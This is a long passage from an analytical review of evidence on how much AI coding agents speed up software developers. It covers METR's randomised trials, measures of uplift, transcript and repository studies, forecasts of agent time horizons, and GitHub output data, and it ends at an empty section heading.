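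Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers (4% of their time) and review or clean up the results (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer tried for at least an hour to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code by hand. This is consistent with METR's separate evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone, in which even the code that passed every test needed repair.

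### Objections to the slowdown

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and Willison suggested that the learning curve might explain the slowdown. But Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had and hadn't used it before, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, who was slower with AI, reported having had over 100 hours of experience. Counting both brings the effect for experienced users to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show what hundreds of hours of practice would do, but inexperience looks like a weak explanation for the slowdown.

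Another possibility is that developers took longer with AI because they did more. On tasks with AI they wrote 47% more code for each hour of forecast work, though a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.16), and the code may only have been wordier. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if larger tasks explained the slowdown. But this comparison relies on the developers' own impressions, and they badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

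The result also holds up when the data are analysed differently. Developers reported their own hours, but on tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the reports. Among developers who finished every task they had committed to, it was 21%. For tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the trial, the researchers filled in review times that strongly favoured working either with or without AI, which gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%.

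The trial may have made AI look worse than it is. Heavy users may have stayed away because they didn't want to give up AI on half their tasks, and several participants said the experiment had led them to use it too much. The trial also had only 16 developers. The interval's lower end was already close to zero, and the interval widened somewhat when the researchers accounted for the chance that they could have drawn different developers. The evidence against the large speedup everyone predicted is therefore stronger than the evidence for a slowdown.

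There is more doubt about how widely the result applies than about whether it is correct. Developers slowed down more on familiar kinds of tasks. One who was new to Git hooks, small scripts that run when code changes, thought AI had saved three hours. Becker and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which developers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI. That was a small new program, but the developers in Becker's study maintained huge old ones. They resemble the METR maintainers who fixed issues in a fraction of the time that contractors needed, so AI had much less time to save them. The researchers explicitly don't claim that AI slows down most developers.

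After the trial, 69% of participants kept using Cursor, so most evidently still found it useful. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be a benefit even when the work takes longer.

### The late-2025 trial

A single trial can't measure improvement, and METR began another in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong with it. The new trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

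METR (2026) gives these changes in the time a task takes when the developer can use AI:

| Trial and group | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means developers were faster with AI. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither group's result shows a speedup on its own. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, put the speedup for the whole sample at 6%.

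### Who and what the second trial missed

More developers than before refused to take part, or dropped out, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. These developers presumably expected the most from AI. If they were even partly right, leaving them out makes the average speedup look too small.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

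A trial could miss a large effect if developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has 30 hours of work, measured by how long it would take without AI. With AI, 20 hours of that work take 6% less time and the other ten take half as long. The total falls to 23.8 hours, a saving of 21%. If the developer withholds those ten hours of work, the trial records a saving of only 6%.

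However, the 30% to 50% figure is a share of developers, and it gives little indication of how many tasks they withheld. METR thinks the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which limits the bias.

The bias also depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can. In the new data, TFD found that developers were 12% faster with AI on tasks where they had forecast it would save at least an hour, and 5% faster on the rest, so their forecasts were only a little help in identifying the tasks AI would speed up. TFD then assumed that half the data was missing and that the missing half resembled the most favourable cases in the sample, which gives a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high number, but the withheld tasks, such as the one that would take 20 hours by hand, may still have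 been more extreme than anything in the sample.

Lower pay probably made both problems worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing to take part. The pay cut also makes the refusals weaker evidence that AI had improved, although METR's interviews suggest that developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks once they learned that they couldn't use AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to abandon the tasks that are hardest to do by hand, the remaining ones are easier, and working without AI looks faster than it is.

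Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Counting the whole wait makes AI look too slow, because it ignores the advantage of being able to get other work done in the meantime. Counting only the minutes spent typing prompts may make AI look too fast, because switching between tasks also takes time. METR doesn't know how large this error is.

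Finally, some developers said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and documents they wrote, differed when they used AI. Comparing times doesn't account for these differences, and the direction of the effect is unclear.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the real effect but a poor guide to its size.

### How much changed between the trials

The returning developers took 0.82 times as long with AI as without it, compared with 1.19 times for all 16 developers in the first trial, a fall of 31%. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for this fall is about 5% to 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, even though the interval for the late-2025 effect includes zero.

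The comparison has other weaknesses. The ten who returned may not have been typical of the 16. The ratio could also have fallen because developers had lost practice at working without AI. Even a real gain would reflect better models, a move to more capable agents and greater skill in using them. The trials therefore support the view that AI became more useful to experienced developers during 2025, but they don't show how much of that came from the models.

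### Three measures of uplift

Each trial compares times for a list of tasks, but the tasks people want to do also change once they have AI. In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures of uplift:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person could do their pre-AI tasks if they had AI.
- Uplift in value is how many times as much value a person produces with AI, when they are free to change their tasks.
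- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the tasks a person does with AI available would take without it.

Under certain assumptions, they always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR's example is an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents:

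| | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Number before AI | Number with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |

An engineer's old tasks took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, so the uplift is 8/6, or 33%. The same engineer's new tasks take eight hours with the same AI tool and would take 12 without it, so the uplift is 12/8, or 50%.

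The uplift in value depends on how useful extra pull requests are when the number of documents stays the same. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, doubling the pull requests raises it from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.7, an increase of 41%.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the general result in *Formal Uplift*, and the example shows why it holds. With AI, the engineer could do the old tasks in six hours and use the remaining two to do a third more of everything, which would raise value by a third. The engineer chose a different mix, which must be worth at least as much, so value rose by at least a third.

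The new mix of tasks is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old one. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of each of the new tasks in eight hours. They preferred to do four documents and four pull requests, so that mix must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one.

The gap between the measures grows with the change in speed. In the second row of this table, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document still takes an hour:

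| Time for a pull request | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour → 30 minutes | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 hours → 1 hour | +67% | +124% | +200% |

As agents improve, it therefore matters more which of the three a study measures. METR calls low-value work that people take on only because AI has made it easy "Cadillac tasks". One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. The author had hardly written any personal software before, which suggests that it was never worth much effort. The time saved still looks enormous, because agents can now build software that would take an unskilled person months.

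### When the order can reverse

The proof assumes that people have the same number of working hours before and after AI, choose their tasks to produce the most value, and know how long each task takes with and without AI. It assumes that what they consider valuable stays the same, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. Cunningham and Whitfill also assume that AI never makes a task slower.

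METR's first trial gives reason to doubt two of these assumptions, since developers were slower with AI but believed they were faster. Suppose the engineer in the example thinks AI speeds up pull requests, but each one actually takes 1.25 hours instead of one. The old tasks would then take nine hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 8/9, a loss of 11%. Now the engineer moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests and completes two documents and 4.8 pull requests. Those would have taken 6.8 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 6.8/8 (a loss of 15%), which is now lower than uplift on old tasks.

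The order can also fail for more ordinary reasons. People may use AI on a task it doesn't yet help with, to learn how to use it. Employees may not be trying to produce the most value for their employer. There is also no single correct way to divide a person's work into tasks.

### Where the trials and a survey fit

METR (2026) suggests that the tasks in both trials lie between old and new ones, because developers chose them without knowing whether they could use AI. In early 2025, developers didn't seem to have changed what they worked on, so all three measures were probably close together.

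By late 2025, some developers were choosing different tasks because of agents. Some of the tasks they withheld from the second trial would have been worth doing by hand, so the trial missed a real gain in value. Others may have been worth doing only with an agent, in which case the trial missed time savings that were worth little. The trial may therefore understate the time developers saved by more than it understates the value they gained.

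METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, a quarter of them software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

One of METR's examples shows how AI can greatly speed up a week's work without adding much value. A researcher spends a tenth of the week on a website that would take 30 times as long without AI, and AI makes no difference to the rest. That week's work would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without AI, even if the website hardly matters.

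When the survey asked the same question retrospectively, the median respondent estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. These self-reported estimates may be too optimistic. Developers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

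### Seven people's transcripts at METR

Logs of ordinary work avoid the trials' recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI. But they only contain tasks that people chose to do with AI, so they provide little evidence of how much AI speeds up the tasks developers did before they had it.

METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate, from a shortened version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI to produce the parts that succeeded. METR compared this with the time the person had spent, measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time without AI was between 1.5 and 13 times as long, depending on the person.

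METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on uplift. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of human estimates, but they tended to be higher, and only 34 human estimates were available for comparison. The staff's own estimates of their time savings were all lower than the calculated savings. The calculation may also miss time that people spent reading code or thinking about it, because it counts only periods with a typed message.

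The choice of tasks inflates the figures further. In a sample of eight pull requests by one person, work that they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. Suppose that person had spent eight hours on tasks that would otherwise have taken 32, which is a fourfold speedup. If the extra work was worth nothing, only 17 of the 32 hours would count, and the speedup would fall to about twofold. The extra work was probably worth something, so the gain in value would be between twofold and fourfold.

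The speedup also applies to only part of the day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours, then spends four hours in meetings, is 2.5 times as fast over the whole day.

The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may therefore save a lot of time, though someone with spare agents may also give them less valuable work. METR's data can't separate these effects. They also cover only one month, so they can't show whether the agents had improved.

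### OpenAI's Codex repository

Epoch AI used a similar method to follow one project over time. It took 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 in the public repository for OpenAI's Codex, and had three language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each one without AI. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked on the code.

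| Quarter | Days of work counted | At least 12 hours' worth | At least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI highlights that the share of days with more than 24 hours' worth of work, which no engineer could do unaided, rose from 2% to 8%. But the 2% represents only two days. The larger numbers from later quarters are better evidence of an increase, because the share rose about eightfold between late 2025 and spring 2026.

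The share of very productive days didn't rise during 2025, and the share of days with at least 12 hours' worth of work fell by half after the first quarter. That drop doesn't show that agents got worse, because the repository was new in April 2025 and a young project may have had more large pieces to build. Still, the study provides no evidence of rapid improvement in 2025, when benchmark scores were climbing steeply.

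The 24-hour line is also uncertain. The three models ranked the pull requests by size in nearly the same order, but on a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates were 2.5 times too high, a "24-hour" day would contain 9.6 hours of work, which a person could do without AI. An error by a constant factor would affect the estimated hours more than their trend over time.

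The repository doesn't show how many hours people worked or what they would have built without AI. Epoch AI therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

### Anthropic's engineers

Anthropic (2025) compared two months within the period. It analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from its own staff, taken from February and August 2025:

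| | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of tool calls without human input, average | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Estimated task complexity, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Share of transcripts that involve new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share that involve design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

The agent was doing more than twice as much between human messages, as one would expect from better multi-step tool use, but staff were also giving it different work. Building a new feature probably takes more tool calls than explaining a piece of code, so the average chain of calls could get longer even if the agent handled each kind of task as before. Comparing pass rates on suites with different mixes of tasks has the same problem.

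The rise in feature work alone probably doesn't account for the longer chains. As a rough check, suppose that chains had one average length for new features and another for everything else, and that neither changed between February and August. For the overall average to rise from 9.8 calls to 21.2, feature work would need to average about 53 calls and all other work fewer than three, which seems very unlikely.

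Harder tasks within each category might explain the increase in steps. The complexity rating went up, and a difficult feature needs more steps than an easy one. But engineers would have had little reason to give the agent harder work if it kept failing, so better agents may have caused the change in tasks. Anthropic considers this possible but notes that teams may instead have adopted the tool for different purposes.

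A long chain of tool calls doesn't guarantee a good result. An agent that takes 21 calls to do what used to take 10 has become less efficient, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the longer chains succeeded. Its samples show the relative shares of different kinds of work, but not whether staff built more features in total.

Anthropic also surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive with it, compared with 28% and 20% a year earlier. Their answers weren't anonymous, and they had to remember how productive AI had made them a year before. They also said 27% of their AI-assisted work wouldn't have happened without AI, including nice-to-have data dashboards and experiments that would have cost too much to run by hand. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

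Merged pull requests per engineer rose 67% when Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code. That agrees with the direction of the survey, but this number can also rise when people split their work into smaller pull requests.

### Keeping the task and changing the model

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave everyone the same task and assigned the AI model at random, rather than letting people choose their tasks. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

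Nobody had to work without AI, which removed the main reason people refused to take part in the earlier trial, and participants couldn't withhold tasks. However, the result covers only one task, which may suit the newer model unusually well, and both models date from 2026. Repeating the study with a model from 2024 and one from late 2025 would measure the improvement between those years much more directly than METR's two trials can.

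## Extending the 2024–2025 trend and checking the forecasts

If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, data up to the end of 2025 imply that sometime between early 2027 and mid-2028, agents will have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a month. Results from 2026 allow a partial check of this forecast.

### From five hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching a month from there takes log₂(167 × 60 / 320) = 4.97 doublings, or about five. METR's January 2026 release gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend line starts:

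| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 122 hours | February 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours | September 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours | July 2028 |

Changing the starting year moves the forecast date for one-month tasks by about 17 months. The noise in Opus 4.5's score matters less. Its 95% interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and starting from its two ends gives dates six months apart at the fastest rate, nine at the middle rate and 14 at the slowest. Errors in the human task times also have a smaller effect on the rate, changing doubling times by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. That would move the date by about six weeks at the fastest rate and three months at the slowest.

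None of the starting years is clearly right. The line from 2019 includes years before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning. The line from 2024 follows recent progress more closely, but it is based on few models and METR gives no interval for it. The 95% interval for the middle rate alone allows any date from May 2027 to February 2028.

All three lines also extend well beyond the data. METR's suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and the horizon would pass that length halfway through the five doublings.

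### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts based on the long-run trend were too slow. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend since 2019 and got a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The date depends on the trend used. If the horizon grows from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, it reaches one month in December 2028 at their long-run doubling time of 207 days, but in November 2027 at the 143 days they measured for 2024 models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) expected agents to handle week-long tasks if the trend lasted another two to four years, so in 2027 at the earliest. As late as April 2026, Lee described a projection that put week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. METR's latest results suggest that agents reached a one-week horizon in 2026.

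Forecasts of faster progress were also wrong. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding good arguments for expecting much more reinforcement learning to drive very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than in 2024, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days instead of every 185.

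Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how quickly a reasonable estimate can go out of date. In mid-January, Cotra noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

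Opus 4.6's score was weaker evidence of acceleration than it looked, because the three trends in the table predicted horizons of 7 to 10 hours for its release date, all within METR's very wide interval for the model. Cotra also relied on the fact that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler. These projects would take a person weeks or months, though the agents had unusually precise instructions.

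Other forecasters expected growth to slow back to a doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. They argued that reinforcement learning had sped up progress because companies were scaling it up from a very low level. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power for training a model, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by only 9%, but once it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

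### METR's November 2026 update

METR could not use its older suite to check any of these forecasts to the end. On 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The three trend lines pass 16 hours in April, June and October 2026, and a working month is ten times as long.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on 20 November, with results from tasks far longer than those in the older suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

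A 40-hour week is closest to the middle trend, which predicted 36 hours for the date of the update, compared with 89 for the fastest trend and 19 for the slowest. Forty hours is well above the median of Cotra's January forecast, at about the 80th percentile. But it is less than half of the 100 hours Cotra guessed in March, and going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months at the new rate. Models that METR has not yet measured may already be above 40 hours.

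Going from a week to a month would take another two doublings, or a little over seven months at this rate, which puts the one-month horizon around the middle of 2027. Starting again from Claude Opus 4.5 and using a doubling time of 3.6 months throughout gives May 2027, so the newer data narrow the range mainly by making the slowest trend unlikely.

METR did not time people on most of the new tasks, and according to Faisal, the human times are mostly estimates. Independent errors in such estimates partly cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate long tasks would not. An increase from 320 minutes to 40 hours is 2.9 doublings in about a year, or one every four months. If the long tasks take half as long as METR thinks, the increase is only 1.9 doublings, or one every six months, which is close to the slowest trend.

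The results were also worse where success depended on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now rate as "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to stay hard to establish. Developers also have more trouble using reinforcement learning for such work. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree.

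### If AI speeds up AI research

The main argument for faster growth is that AI companies use coding agents to build their next models. If better agents speed up research, the next agents arrive sooner and speed up research further, so the doubling time gets shorter.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

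Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's help.

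The figure of two relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Index scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

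Forecasts also depend on whether the pace rose permanently or the models made a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit one jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a year of data is not much for telling the two possibilities apart, and outsiders can't test the unreleased models.

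*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

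Some people who followed the field closely had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In METR's pilot, people worked faster on a fixed research task with the newer model, which supports the proposed mechanism. But the task was well defined, and research also involves waiting for experiments and choosing which ones to run.

News reports made the finding sound broader than it was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the company as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers only improvement on well-specified tasks, and the time horizons of public models don't yet show a doubling of the pace. If the growth rate had doubled since late 2025, horizons would now double every two months or less, but the reported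 doubling time is 3.6 months, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. METR's estimate and the public horizons may still be compatible, because a trend line fitted to several years of models would hide a recent change and companies keep some of their strongest models private. If the acceleration carried over fully to horizons, they would grow from a week to a month in less than four months instead of more than seven.

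### Limits on computing power and long tasks

One reason growth might slow is that companies can't keep multiplying their spending on computing power for many more years. The easy gains from scaling up reinforcement learning should run out sooner.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this argument some support. It found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that models attempt without external tools, in a set-up that reinforcement learning has not focused on. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. The contrast is weak evidence, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

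METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against this argument. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the company's acceleration. If so, better methods caused much of it, and limits on computing power may slow progress less than the argument assumes. But experiments also need computing power, so a shortage could still hold back researchers who have plenty of capable agents.

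Even a slowdown would not delay the one-month horizon much. If agents could do week-long tasks in November 2026 and their time horizon doubled every seven months from then on, they would be able to do month-long tasks in early 2028.

A shortage of long tasks could also slow growth. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts with results that a program can check, and a task that takes a person a month is expensive to write and test. Each attempt at a long task also uses more computing power, and a pass or fail after thousands of tool calls reveals little about which calls were mistakes. This explanation seems plausible, but the reported doubling time shows no sign of a slowdown for tasks that take a person up to about a week.

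Cotra gives a reason agents might not need such training. One-hour tasks are hard to divide because every action depends on what the last one revealed. Month-long software projects are easier to split among several people, and projects that take years almost always need splitting. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and all of them would keep much more detailed records than human teams do.

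Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from an overall understanding that never gets written down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. Longer tasks may therefore become easier for agents relative to their length, but only if someone can divide them. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed rating long tasks by how many days a large team would need, which would exclude difficulty that comes only from the amount of work.

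### Whether the trend says anything about real work

A more basic objection is that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which equal steps mean equal improvements. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts this with temperature, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. A small rise in a benchmark score might therefore reflect a huge improvement, or the reverse. Nguyen and Fithian found an example in the flat stretch of METR's scale between 2 and 30 minutes.

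The objection weakens claims about the pace of progress more than it weakens the one-month projection. METR's figure of 1.9 depends on every point on Anthropic's index being equal, and a different scale could give a different ratio from the same test results. The projection estimates when agents will pass half of the month-long tasks in some collection, which doesn't require a scale of general ability. It does require that past growth in minutes is a guide to future growth, and that the collection resembles work someone wants done.

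Ramez Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies challenges that last assumption. According to Faisal, Naam puts internal horizons at 80% success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Naam compares these with estimates that, extrapolated to METR's scale, come to roughly nine and six hours. METR's November result suggests that the extrapolation was roughly right. Models' 80% horizons have usually been between a quarter and an eighth of their 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of five to ten hours. Most of the gap between the internal horizons and the extrapolated estimates probably comes from the difference between METR's tasks and the companies' own work.

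Part of that difference may come from how the tasks are timed. If the companies timed employees who know the code, their horizons would look much shorter than METR's, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues. Critics have also suggested that some of the internal tasks are impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would need to pass 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the example curve used earlier for a one-hour horizon, that alone would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter. Naam also had little data on Anthropic's models, which may be better at this work.

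If the gap stayed at 33 to 41 times, or a little over five doublings, agents would reach a given horizon on the companies' own work about a year and a half after reaching it on METR's tasks. If OpenAI's internal horizon kept falling further behind the extrapolated one, as it did in Naam's data, the delay would get longer every month, and engineers could not use the benchmark trend to predict when agents would complete month-long tasks in real projects.

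## From more code to shipped software and changed jobs

A benchmark task ends when the code passes its tests, but a company gains little until that code reaches a product people use. Someone first has to review the code, combine it with other changes and publish a new version. Developers who adopt AI write far more code but publish only modestly more releases. The evidence on jobs is thinner, and most of it predates the widespread use of coding agents.

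### What 100,000 developers produced

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public GitHub records with confidential Microsoft data on more than 100,000 developers and compares three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, work while the developer watches. Background agents, such as OpenAI's Codex running remotely, take a task and return a pull request.

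The researchers followed each developer's output from lines of code to finished software. Developers save a set of related changes as a "commit", group commits into a pull request, and package a version of the project as a release. The researchers matched each adopter with a GitHub user who was similarly active at the same time one year earlier. They avoided matches from the same year because those users might have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

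The table shows the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over. The last column is the sum of the unrounded effects.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Background agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
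| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

Cumulative gains in commits grew from about 40% with autocomplete to 140% with interactive agents and 180% with background agents. The gains were smaller for projects (about 50%) and releases (30%). The figure for releases leaves out background agents, which can't publish a release themselves.

These are averages of each developer's own percentage change, so someone who makes one commit a fortnight counts as much as someone who makes 20 a week. With interactive agents, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active. Weighting the four groups by their earlier output gives a rise in total commits of roughly 70%, compared with the 109% in the table.

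### Did the tools cause the increase?

People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool appear to cause work they would have done anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested this with two products that have no AI features. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed a short burst of activity but no clear lasting gain. People who began using Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way everywhere, still made 23% more commits months later. Docker may make people more productive, so 23% may overstate the bias. Subtracting it from the 109% for interactive agents would still leave a large effect.

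Matching adopters with users from a year earlier creates another risk, because anything else that changed between the two years could look like an effect of AI. The two groups followed the same trend in the 11 weeks before adoption, so a gradual change is unlikely to explain the difference. But the shared trend doesn't rule out something that happened at the time of adoption, such as a new job or project.

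The effects also varied a lot between tools. Commits rose 199% with Claude Code, 94% with Codex as an interactive agent, and 43% with GitHub's interactive agent. Releases rose 29% with Claude Code and hardly at all with the other two. Claude Code may be better, or it may attract developers who would benefit more from any agent, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the best evidence that the better models of 2025 increased output in ordinary work comes from people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. Their gain in commits levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose underlying model stayed the same, showed no such rise. However, the data cover only about a month after Opus 4.5's release.

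Other studies found much smaller effects. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written code in 30 million commits. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that this raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. The 3.6% average includes developers who rarely use AI, so it should be lower than the gain among adopters. METR's randomised trials also found much smaller changes in speed. The agents very probably increased output, but the 180% figure depends too much on the method to be used as a measure of productivity.

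### What the release counts miss

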